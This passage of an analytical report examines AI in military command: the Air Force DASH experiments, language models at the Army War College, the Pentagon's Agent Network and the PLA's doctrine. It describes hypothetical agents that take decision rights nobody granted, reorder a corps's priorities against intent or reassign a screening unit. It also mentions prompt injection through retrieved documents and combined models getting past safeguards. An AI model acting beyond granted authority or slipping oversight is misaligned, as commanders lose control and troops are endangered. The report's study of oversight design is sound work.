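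| Decision | Recommends one plan | The commander picks the best of a list that someone else drew up |

Commanders normally approve the restated mission and the criteria, so an attentive commander can catch most of this. With software, people may make some of these choices much earlier, when they write the program or its instructions, as Patriot's engineers did with its firing criteria. The testing may also move into software. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's prediction that AI will transform military wargames.

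### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, and ran three in Las Vegas in 2025. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, which began in April and lasted two weeks. Programmers worked alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and built tools for one part of the battle managers' job at a time.

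The task in DASH 2 that summer was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six company teams and one Air Force team took part, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The programmers first watched crews work without software, and the final demonstrations compared crews with and without it on roughly 20 problems.

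DASH 3 set the harder task of producing whole courses of action in a simulated battle. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force release by Henley from January 2026, describes seven teams working on this with American, British and Canadian operators. A plan for a single bomber might need a route, a tanker, a cyber attack and strikes on air defences, all at the right times.

Two officers also gave figures for DASH 2. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave his in August 2025, and *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) later recounted them. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave his that September, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

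| Account | Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund, August 2025 | Weapon for a target (DASH 2) | 16 times as fast as people | No figure |
| Department of War, September 2025 | Weapon for a target (DASH 2) | Under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options; accuracy about equal to people's | No figure |
| Claude, September 2025 | Weapon for a target (DASH 2) | About 8 seconds; 10 options, not all fully workable | 16 minutes; 3 options |
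| Henley, January 2026 | Whole course of action (DASH 3) | Under 1 minute; 97% workable for the best system | About 19 minutes; 48% workable |

The accounts of DASH 2 don't agree. Eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes, not the reported 16 times, and ten options are just over three times as many as three, not the reported 30 times. The officers may have measured different things, such as the software alone and a crew using it, or one of them may have confused 16 minutes with a factor of 16. In all the accounts, the software was much faster.

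The quality of the options is less clear. In General Claude's example of a bad option, the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor although the sky was cloudy. According to the Department of War release, a single adjustment to an algorithm would in one case have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. This suggests that some of the errors were easy to fix once found.

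The 97 per cent in DASH 3 compares the best machine system with typical human performance. Henley gives no average for the seven teams, and does not explain who judged the plans or how many there were. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers had to add it by announcing events such as a closed airfield. The result is therefore weak evidence that the software had stopped making the kind of mistake General Claude described.

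The human score is also less bad than it looks, because a commander needs only one workable plan. If a crew drafts three plans, as in DASH 2, and each has an independent 48 per cent chance of being workable, at least one will be workable 86 per cent of the time, though the crew still has to recognise which one.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, which combined tools from the first three events while four allied countries observed (EIN Presswire, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). Ohlund reported much faster decisions but said that the analysis was still going on (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). A Space Force officer led the crew in the next DASH (ExecutiveGov, September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

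All these experiments concern operational execution. Someone else had already chosen the targets and the aim. The problems took a human crew minutes, whereas a campaign plan takes a staff days or weeks. A plan is workable in this sense if the aircraft, fuel and timing allow it, but it can still be the wrong thing to do.

### Language models at the Army War College

Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 came closer to campaign planning and policy. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), published in Military Strategy Magazine, describes how officers used Scale AI's Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

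On 18 July a team on a course for senior army staffs planned a Pacific operation in a war game. The instructors had initially discouraged the use of AI, but once they allowed it the team immediately turned to the AI tool Donovan. The first plan looked sound but didn't account for limited resources. The team noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into play, and one member still replied, "The machine said it was okay." The team lost time on the bad plan and nearly lost the game. The remark is a clear example of automation bias, and the rest of the episode shows anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea.

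In the other exercise, on 1 July, students training as army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial one. The lead facilitator noticed that neither the students nor Donovan had brought up Taiwan, which was also absent from the scenario and the students' papers.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI by design cannot do abductive reasoning, which they define as inference about problems without precedent. The exercise can't support such a general claim. The text that language models learn from already covers a possible conflict over Taiwan, so Donovan probably had the relevant material and did not connect it to the question. The students, who can reason abductively, missed Taiwan as well. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced it.

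A more modest reading is that the system answered the question as the students framed it, and nobody asked what that framing left out. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It consists of two exercises, and they report no comparison with a similar team working without AI.

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in July 2025, compared three designs for a staff that uses AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own subtasks. Researchers used language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with three workshops of experienced officers, to develop the designs and look for weaknesses (reprinted in Republic of Agora, 2025). They tested each design against three operations from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a missile and air campaign, and a landing. The "adaptive"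 staff performed best in all three.

This is useful for comparing designs but gives little evidence of whether any of them would beat a conventional staff. Language models helped generate and test the staffs, so a weakness the models share could have gone unnoticed. An exercise in which a human opponent tried to defeat the plans would be more convincing.

### A ranking after the political limits change

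Suppose the division that has to secure the port has four plans. The staff ranks them by expected casualties plus 10 for each day the plan takes, and the lowest total is best. The last column contains an estimate that the staff could have made but did not include in the ranking.

| Plan | Days | Own casualties | Cost | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a neutral neighbour's territory | 4 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
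| Advance along the coast road | 6 | 90 | 150 | 400 |
| Land from the sea | 5 | 130 | 180 | 150 |
| Besiege the port | 20 | 20 | 220 | 600 |

The government now forbids the army to enter the neutral country, which rules out the best plan. The other three stay in the same order because each plan is rated only on its own figures, so the coast road now ranks first.

Even this result depends on how the staff scores the plans. Some staffs rank the plans on each criterion and add up the ranks, which gives the neutral route 3, the siege 5, and the other two 6 each. Banning the neutral route then changes how the other plans compare, because all three tie at 4 when they are ranked without it.

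The government then decides that the operation must not kill more than 200 civilians. Only the sea landing, which came third in the original ranking, satisfies both limits. Software that still ranks by speed and losses will recommend the coast road, with its 400 expected deaths, because its calculations are correct but its criteria leave out the government's new limits.

A careful staff might test the recommendation by varying how many casualties a day is worth. Among the three plans that avoid the neutral country, the coast road ranks first at any value from 5 to 40. But varying the weights can't expose a missing criterion, so the choice looks robust even though the scoring leaves out civilian deaths.

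Finally, suppose the government opens negotiations and no longer needs the port quickly. If delay carries no weight, the siege becomes the least burdensome plan for the army, though it would kill the most civilians. Because the aim has changed, the staff can't safely reuse any of the old ranking and has to go back to mission analysis.

The American war in Vietnam shows what happens when nobody revises a bad criterion. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that captured ground meant little, so the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured the enemy's determination to keep fighting. A later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure, yet the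 military had kept using it.

Gallitelli still sees a use for numbers, citing Christopher Lawrence's analysis of 752 battles, which found that force ratios and casualty estimates helped in judging how a battle might end. Staffs and software should both keep the criteria but be free to question them. Staffs could instruct a language model to list what the criteria omit before it ranks anything, and to stop when new guidance conflicts with the criteria. Organisers could test this in a future DASH by announcing a political limit in a news bulletin halfway through, without changing the software's settings, and counting how often the crew or the software revised the ranking.

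### Four arguments about AI staffs

Supporters argue that AI frees commanders and their staffs for judgement. War on the Rocks declared in April 2025 that the era of planners gathering limited data by hand and putting fixed options on slides was over. In DASH 3 the software saved at least 18 minutes per problem, which a crew could use to ask whether the plan served the aim. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part and was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But a starting point also misled the Pacific team. The order of work probably matters a lot. Wilcox and Metcalf advise thinking about a problem before putting it to the machine, which would take up little of the time saved.

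Critics reply that the software narrows what commanders see. Two of the DASH 2 systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or about 300 per problem, but reviewing 300 solutions at 10 seconds each would take 50 minutes, three times as long as a crew took to plan by hand. Nobody will do that, so the commander sees whatever the software ranks highest. According to Collins, the two systems ranked their options by the situation and the commander's intent, so the programmers' reading of that intent matters more than the number of options. Many of the 300 may also be small variations on one idea. Developments Today's *The debate is shifting from approval points to design architecture* describes a proposal to build human control into earlier stages, because final approval comes after the machine has narrowed the choice. A simpler improvement would be to show the commander the best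 plan of each distinct type and let the staff see what the software discarded.

Shared models could also make staffs think alike. If ten headquarters use one model, they may all overlook the same thing, and an enemy with a similar model could guess their plans. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* warns of a related danger, that AI decision loops reinforce their own assumptions and widen the gap between intent and outcome. It is plausible that shared models would make plans more alike, but neither DASH nor the war college games measured this. Officers who attended the same schools and read the same manuals already think alike to some extent, so a test would need to compare staffs with and without the software. This would be easy to do by giving ten of each the same problem and counting the distinct plans. The government-owned platform that ExecutiveGov describes, which runs competing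 companies' programs side by side, could make plans more varied, though less so if those programs rely on the same underlying model.

The last worry is that planning skill will decay. Wilcox and Metcalf expect reliance on AI to erode critical thinking, but they did not measure this, and no single exercise could. The danger still matters because CSIS wants smaller staffs whose members can take over if the networks fail, which would leave fewer officers to plan by hand. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) calls for officers to learn how agents work and how to build them, which is a different skill from planning without them. The Air Force could check for decay by repeating the DASH 3 test every year with the software switched off, using the existing human results as a baseline. That baseline is low, which suggests there may be less skill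 to lose in this kind of task than critics assume.

### Petraeus's forecast for 2030

In October 2026 David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, predicted that armed forces would have "agentic AI staff officers" in four years. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) reports that he described them as officers who never sleep, eat or take a break. Later that month he said such agents would go beyond monitoring and reporting to "directing action", according to NDTV Profit's *Nobel Laureate-Level AI Model By December?* (2026).

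If a staff officer's job is to draft and compare plans, the forecast seems likely to come true and may already have. Software drafted and compared plans in DASH in 2025, and Maven already ranks courses of action, according to NDTV. GPT-4o's failures at the war college are weak evidence of how AI will perform in 2030.

There is much less evidence that AI can direct action than that it can help plan it. Petraeus's example of directing action, in a talk that NDTV covered, is an agent that watches the air picture and launches an interceptor at an incoming drone. That resembles Patriot's task against missiles, where the class of target is narrow and there is little time to ask anyone. People made the final decisions in the DASH experiments, so the results can't show how well agents would do alone. None of the published results shows an AI staff noticing a change in the aim or the political limits,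 which a human staff officer is supposed to report to the commander.

*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay that Petraeus co-wrote, contends that the side that waits for human approval will lose. This may be true of interceptors, but it is much less convincing for plans. Most of the time saved in DASH came from drafting plans, and a force can keep that gain while a person reviews them. If a bomber mission takes six hours to arm, refuel and fly, a five-minute review adds about 1.4 per cent to the total.

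## Agent Network: software agents working across levels of command

In the planning experiments, people gave the software one problem at a time and then read its answers. The Pentagon designed Agent Network, launched on 25 June 2026, to work without waiting for a question. Its AI agents choose their own sources, tools and subtasks. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Such an agent makes many small choices before any officer sees a result, and usually nobody in the chain of command has said who should make those choices.

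### What the Pentagon has announced

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the programme with the Indo-Pacific, European and Southern Commands, which each run American operations in one region. Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, and Lumbra, a start-up led by former soldiers and intelligence officers, supply the underlying technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where targets will appear. The Department of War (2026) set out a much wider scope in its January AI strategy, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the same network could serve both a staff planning months ahead and a cell about to strike one vehicle.

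According to the launch announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The claim about striking is clear, but the claim about selecting depends on what "select" means. If agents scan 10,000 sites and present ten, an officer chooses among the ten, but the software has already ruled out the other 9,990. Many decisions that can lose a battle, such as where to send the reserve, don't involve targets. "Every decision" would include those, but commanders can take charge only of decisions brought to their attention.

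The department also promised rigorous testing and oversight, though it does not appear to have published any results. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each small piece of text, and so will make things up when a task needs more. But an agent can work through a task at greater length or pass a calculation to an ordinary program. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme raised a more serious problem, saying that it is a major challenge to keep track of how every agent performs. Stanley told Congress in May that GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon platform, had already deployed more than 60,000 agents.

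Lumbra raised $25 million from investors in November. *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026) relays the company's description of its software. One component traces each claim an agent makes back to the source data so that experts can check it. Another enforces policies and keeps evaluating the agents while people use them.

### What existing tests take for granted

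Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence existing tests can justify in such systems. They collected 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, which gave them eight assumptions in all. They then compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents drawn from the research literature.

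| What testers assume | Main property of agents that weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent devises new actions on the way to its goal |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| The list of connected tools and systems is fixed | The list can grow after certification |
| Repeated runs show how a stable system behaves | Each step feeds the next, so small differences build up |
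| A test result stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour although the software stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent adjusts its priorities to the situation |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents hand one another subtasks in ordinary language |
| An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Most of the properties above, in combination |

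Testers learn less about an agent from repeated runs because small chances of divergence add up over many steps. If two identical runs have a 99 per cent chance of making the same choice at each step, they have only a 61 per cent chance of still being on the same path after 50 steps, and a 13 per cent chance after 200. Two staffs could therefore put the same question to the same software and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake.

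Testing the parts of a system separately can be even more misleading. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two AI models each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time.

Confidence in a system depends on a claim about how it will behave, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim in the field. Richard and colleagues think that agents mainly weaken the argument. Testers may run a test well and report it accurately, but the system may have changed by the time a unit relies on it.

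The researchers tested no agents. They inferred the problems from documents and about a dozen interviews with people they chose through personal contacts. Classified programmes may already have solved these problems. The researchers consider the largest gap to be whether people can supervise agents effectively, but they left that question for later research. The paper is therefore good evidence of what published testing methods can't yet establish, but it doesn't show that Agent Network works badly.

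### Decision rights that nobody assigned

An officer receives decision rights from a superior, who can limit or revoke them, but a software agent can acquire them just by doing its job. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with invented scenarios, including one in which an agent maintains a naval task group's shared map of ships and aircraft.

The naval agent looks for gaps in the map and decides which radar, aircraft or allied report to query next. This is useful, but a commander reasons from what is on the map, so the agent partly decides what the commander considers. It also judges its own work, since it both identifies the gaps and fills them. An enemy could redirect the agent's search by planting a sentence in a document it retrieves, because language models do not reliably separate information from instructions.

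The agent then carries its conclusions forward. Suppose that at three in the morning it detects an unidentified, slow-moving vessel, infers that it is a fishing boat, and starts checking it once an hour instead of every ten minutes. The officer who takes over at four sees a fishing boat on the map, with no sign that the label is an inference rather than an observation. That officer might have sent a helicopter to look at an unknown vessel, but has no reason to send one to a fishing boat. The inference has also reduced the observations that could disprove it from six an hour to one. Because the software hasn't changed, no rule requires a new test.

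Delegation lets an agent settle disputes that used to reach a person. In one scenario, a planning agent assigns supply, air strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans may conflict. For example, the strikes might need fuel at a forward airfield on day two, while under the supply plan it arrives on day four. In a human staff, the two planners would argue and, if neither gave way, take the dispute to the chief of staff. Here the planning agent picks the date, and the commander may see only a finished plan in which the strikes start two days late.

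Delegation can also cross national borders. When an ally's system joins a coalition network, it brings its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules. This changes who exchanges information with whom, perhaps without any national authority's agreement, though engineers may see only a new connection. It also makes the testers' list of certified systems out of date.

Finally, the agent reorders priorities when the situation changes, and everyone who works from the list follows the new priorities. In Alberts and Hayes's terms, the agent has then changed who decides, who talks to whom and who knows what, without an order. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for National Defense University, Elise Annett and James Giordano describe the human operator as shifting from decision-maker to supervisor, who keeps the right to decide but has less time to use it.

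An armed force can instead assign these rights deliberately. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank's command does this in a separate programme. His staff review which tasks an agent may do alone and which a person must check, and they give it more freedom as it proves reliable. For now, people check all the work. This approach is slower, but people can trace who granted each right and when. It also covers only the choices people think to list, and they may overlook some, such as which source to query next, because they don't see them as decisions.

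### The unit that screens the attack

Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that tracks the status of every unit and proposes new tasks. In one example, it proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. In another, it proposes reassigning the unit screening the main attack one hour before the attack begins. A screening unit spreads out ahead of or beside a larger force to give early warning of the enemy, so reassigning it would leave the attacking force without that warning when it is most vulnerable.

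They don't explain why the agent would propose this, but one plausible reason is that a screen that has reported no contact for six hours looks idle in a database, even though it may be doing exactly what the commander needs. If another sector needs troops, the nearest company that looks idle is an obvious candidate.

Testers could easily miss the fault. They can't try every case, so they group cases that should behave alike and test an example from each group. Both proposals reassign a unit, so testers might group them together, try only the one for the maintenance unit, see a sensible result and move on. Testing more examples helps only slowly. If one in 200 possible reassignments would expose the main force, testers who tried 20 at random would miss them all 90 per cent of the time, and they would need to try about 600 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

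They could instead create a separate group for units that protect other units. That would probably reveal this fault, but it might miss one in which the agent leaves the screen in place and takes away its fuel trucks. Forty units with ten possible tasks and 24 hourly starting times give 9,600 single moves and about 46 million pairs of moves. That is too many to list, so someone has to think of the dangerous combinations.

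In this example the agent only proposes the move, so an officer can still refuse it. But the number of proposals each officer has to review depends on the system's output rather than the size of the staff, and it peaks when the fighting is heaviest. An officer who receives 20 an hour has three minutes for each, and one who receives 240 has 15 seconds. The proposal might accurately describe a company that has been idle for six hours and could reach the eastern sector by 5.40, but leave out the time of the attack, which the officer would have to find on another screen.

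Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject proposals and why. A low rejection rate could mean that the proposals are good or that officers approve them without checking. Planting errors in some proposals would show which explanation is right, as it would for target lists.

The agent's access to other software also matters. If it can only draft an order, another person has to send it and may notice the problem. If it can send orders itself, someone could move the company with one hurried approval, and without an approval step the agent could move it alone. NATO's rule that commanders can't delegate more authority than they hold restricts software only if an engineer builds it in.

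### Initiative or error

Another hypothetical agent coordinates the strategic, operational and tactical levels and reorders priorities between them as a campaign develops. New intelligence may justify a change, or the agent may have misread the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues point out that the agent's output can be identical in both cases and that the uncertainty spreads to lower levels of command.

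Suppose a corps commander wants to keep a port open until a relief convoy has unloaded and, as a lower priority, to hold a bridge inland. At four in the morning, the corps's agent reverses these priorities. It may have done so because a satellite picture shows enemy tanks heading for the bridge. Or nothing may threaten the bridge, and the agent may have treated the port as no longer needed because the first of the convoy's three ships has unloaded.

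| Headquarters | Change that officers see | If tanks are coming | If the agent misread the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | The bridge now ranks above the port | The ranking fits the threat | Two ships still need the port |
| Division | An air-defence battery leaves the port for the bridge | The bridge gets cover in time | The two ships will dock without air cover |
| Brigade | One of the port's two battalions marches to the bridge | The bridge gets reinforcements | Half as many troops guard the port |

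The division's agent receives a short summary stating that the bridge now takes priority, and moves the battery. One level down, the brigade's agent sees the new ranking and the departing battery, and proposes sending a battalion after it. Three levels of command now appear to agree, although two have only repeated the first one's conclusion. Richard and colleagues note that an error can gain authority from each agent that relays it. The troop movements make this error look even more credible, because a map showing most of the force heading for the bridge suggests that the bridge is the main effort.

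The brigade commander has a good chance of noticing. Under American doctrine, soldiers two levels down should remember the commander's intent, and anyone who remembers this one will wonder about the other two ships. But approaching tanks might justify weakening the port, and the display does not show whether there are any. If there is time, the brigade commander should ask the corps why the ranking changed. If the radio is down, the doctrine of initiative isn't much help, because the right action depends on the answer.

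Tracing claims to their sources, as Lumbra describes, would solve part of this. If the threat is real, the trace leads to the satellite picture. If the agent has misread the intent, the trace leads to a report that a ship has unloaded. The report is accurate, but the agent has treated one ship as the whole convoy. The display should therefore also quote the part of the intent that the agent is applying and state how the agent interprets it. An officer who reads "port task complete" and knows that two ships are still at sea can spot the error in seconds.

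Richard and colleagues add that a log shows which information an agent used, but not which item caused its decision. Testers can investigate this by replaying the recorded case with one item changed. If removing the report about the ship returns the port to first place, that report was probably the cause. This method would help an investigator, but it is probably too slow for a brigade commander who has to decide quickly.

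Correcting the error also takes longer than making it. If the corps notices after two hours, someone can restore the old ranking immediately, but the battery has to drive back and set up again, and every agent that stored the conclusion about the port has to delete it.

Richard and colleagues classify reordering priorities as control, which means adjusting forces while they carry out an order. That seems right for a choice between two roads to the same bridge. But if the government sent the convoy to keep a promise to a besieged city, an agent that gives up the port abandons a political aim. That is a strategic decision, which even the corps commander had no right to make.

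### Limits on missions and actions

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't yet support a broad claim that an agent is safe to use in command, but could support narrower claims as methods mature. An army could then trust an agent only for a stated role under stated conditions, such as recommending supply movements in one region. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads, weather and speeds the cars are designed to handle. This is harder for an army because the enemy tries to create conditions that nobody specified.

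A limit on the conditions in which an agent may act therefore works in an unforeseen situation only if something detects that the conditions have changed. A limit on the agent's role is more reliable, because an agent that can't send orders won't move the screening unit by itself in any situation.

Engineers can also build constraints into separate software that checks each action before the agent carries it out. One rule might prevent any unit protecting another from changing its task in the 12 hours before an attack unless the officer leading the attack agrees. This would stop the reassignment of the screen. But if the commander brings the attack forward by telephone and nobody updates the database, the software will apply the rule to the wrong hours. The rule also wouldn't protect the fuel trucks.

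A safer rule lists what the agent may change by itself and requires a person to approve everything else. Designers then don't have to foresee every dangerous situation, though they still have to judge correctly which changes are harmless. If the list leaves out the ranking of the corps's tasks, the commander has to approve the move from port to bridge. This rule can't distinguish initiative from error, but the person who knows what the intent meant reviews both. Richard and colleagues think such constraints work better for limits than for purposes, because a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague to turn into a property that engineers can prove.

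### Monitoring and approvals that expire

Some evidence can come only from watching an agent in use. Testers first run it many times on the same task to learn how much its behaviour normally varies, then look for behaviour outside that range. They can also keep a frozen copy of the certified system, give it some of the same live inputs and compare its outputs with those of the agent in use. This comparison should help reveal gradual changes, such as a memory that fills up with old inferences about fishing boats.

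Monitoring helps less in an unforeseen situation. A good agent should behave differently in new circumstances, so an alarm can't show whether anything is wrong, and the frozen copy is no better prepared for them. If engineers instead have the normal range update automatically, it may gradually come to include bad behaviour.

Richard and colleagues also want the approval to use an agent to have an expiry condition, which could be a date or an event such as a new underlying model, a new connection or a measured change in behaviour. They want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They draw on civilian practice, such as American medical regulators' ability to approve a limited range of future changes to a device in advance.

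Of these remedies, an expiry date requires the least foresight, because people only need to expect that something will change, without knowing what. A regular review before the Iraq war could have prompted someone to compare Patriot's firing criteria with the air traffic it was about to face. But a change can happen the day after a review, so the approval should also lapse when the agent moves to another region, an ally joins the network or the rules of engagement change.

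Turning off an agent in the middle of a battle could do more harm than letting it act on an outdated approval. It would be better for an expired approval to reduce the agent's rights. The naval agent, for instance, could continue to update the map but would need permission to lower the priority of an unidentified ship.

The Pentagon's January strategy makes such approvals difficult to maintain. It calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. If a supplier releases a model every 60 days, testing takes 45 days, and units receive each model after 30, they will be using an untested model for 15 of every 60 days. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to faster adoption, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could therefore waive an expiry date that exists only in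 department policy, but not one that Congress wrote into law.

The strategy justifies this on the grounds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". This is reasonable for some tools, because an older model may make more mistakes than a new one that isn't fully tested. The argument is poor when applied to an agent that can reorder a corps's priorities, because a single misreading moves thousands of soldiers. Annett and Giordano warn that the pace of operations can tempt armed forces to skip continued evaluation, so a waiver board adds to existing pressure.

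### What a pause for approval costs

Richard and colleagues don't measure what it costs to wait for a person, but a simple model shows what matters. Let *p* be the share of an agent's proposed actions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that an officer catches, *H* the harm done by a wrong action and *c* the cost of delaying a right one. A pause is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

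If 1 per cent of the actions are wrong and a careful officer catches 80 per cent of those, the pause is worthwhile when a wrong action does at least 124 times as much harm as delaying a right one. If a hurried officer catches only 10 per cent, a wrong action must do at least 990 times as much harm. A pause too short for real checking can therefore do more harm than good, because it still delays the right actions but catches few of the wrong ones.

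Moving the screening unit passes this test easily, because a ten-minute delay in moving a company usually does little harm, while losing the screen could ruin the attack. Changing the corps's priorities probably passes too, because moving a battery takes much longer than a commander needs to read two sentences. Sensor queries mostly fail the test, since there may be thousands an hour and one bad query rarely matters. Someone can check a sample of them afterwards for sources that the agent has stopped consulting.

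Officers can also check an agent's proposals better when it pauses for approval less often. If an agent makes 60 proposals an hour and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all requires five officers working without a break. If only six need approval, one officer can review them in half an hour.

Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers. If an action is hard to reverse, the last human order should normally stand, so the screen stays where it is. This can do harm if the tanks really are heading for the bridge, so a commander who expects to be out of contact can give advance permission to move the screen.

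The Pentagon could estimate the effects of approval pauses in an exercise before expanding the agents' permissions. Two staffs could fight the same simulated battle with the same agent and the same planted errors, one with the pauses and the other without. The organisers would count the errors each staff caught and the minutes the pauses added.

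## China's army: AI under centralised command

The Pentagon's AI agents work under a chain of individual commanders, each answerable for a unit. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party rather than the state, and their commanders share authority with political officers and Party committees. An AI system in the PLA would also be assisting officers whom the leadership openly doubts.

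### The Party, the commission and the commissars

The Party's Central Military Commission is the only body that can mobilise the PLA. Xi Jinping chairs both it and the state commission that mirrors it, according to The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). The Party commission has seven seats, one of them for the chief of the Joint Staff Department, who runs operational planning.

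Purges have emptied five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the last two members with substantial operational experience. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that this left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo, pointed out in August that one meeting of the Party's Central Committee could refill the commission. The committee met in October and promoted Zhang to the Politburo, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026), but the five seats stayed empty. This supports Lim's view that Xi is willing to tolerate the vacancies.

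Lower down, a commander works beside a political commissar, who looks after loyalty, personnel and morale. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum* names a known or likely commander and commissar for four of the five theatre commands, the headquarters that would run a regional war. Both officers belong to a Party committee that decides important matters collectively. The commander then carries out the military part of the decision and the commissar the political part. In an emergency they may act before the committee decides, but they must report to it afterwards and accept its verdict. Mission command, by contrast, requires officers to act on their own whenever their orders no longer fit the situation.

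The PLA openly discusses its officers' weaknesses. For about a decade, its newspapers have used the slogan "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand a superior's intention, make a decision, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. The Takshashila Institution's *The PLA's Burden of Finished Tasks* (2026) quotes a military writer who complains that troops treat a completed drill as a milestone passed, although the enemy will not wait until they are ready. The PLA also has little recent combat experience, so its leaders hope to "learn warfare from the laboratory", according to ISW's *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*.

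### What "intelligentised" command means

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three stages: mechanisation, which brought machinery; informatisation, which brought networks and data; and intelligentisation, which brings AI. Iida (2022) studied their debate in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* and found that they expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and officers each making up for what the other lacks.

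The official position is that people should stay in charge. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), an article in PLA Daily, the commission's newspaper, preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". The article's reasons were that AI works within limits set by its algorithms and cannot take responsibility for a decision.

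Lim searched PLA Daily by keyword for articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision over AI-enabled operations. These rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share that included this statement grew only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. The PLA has kept to its position as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, but it has not become much more insistent. Nothing appears in the newspaper without authorisation, so the counts measure official commitment rather than what officers believe.

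Chinese texts are less consistent about where planning ends and execution begins. In *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military*, Sun Bolin (2026), a major general from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, expects machines to take over much calculation and analysis and even routine planning, although the slogan reserves planning for humans. He writes that AI could also generate orders automatically from the battlefield situation, which could reduce a command post to a few key people. Large models need buildings, power and maintenance, but a modern command post has to be small, mobile and dispersed, so he would keep the models at a central base that serves many posts. He still puts humans first, and he concedes that large models for command have not yet made a substantive breakthrough.

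### The virtual commander in Shijiazhuang

In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College, in Shijiazhuang, had built an AI commander with supreme authority over simulated Chinese forces (Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*). The team wanted to test war plans, such as those for Taiwan or the South China Sea, in large simulations. These simulations need someone in overall command to react when a battle goes wrong, but senior commanders are few and busy.

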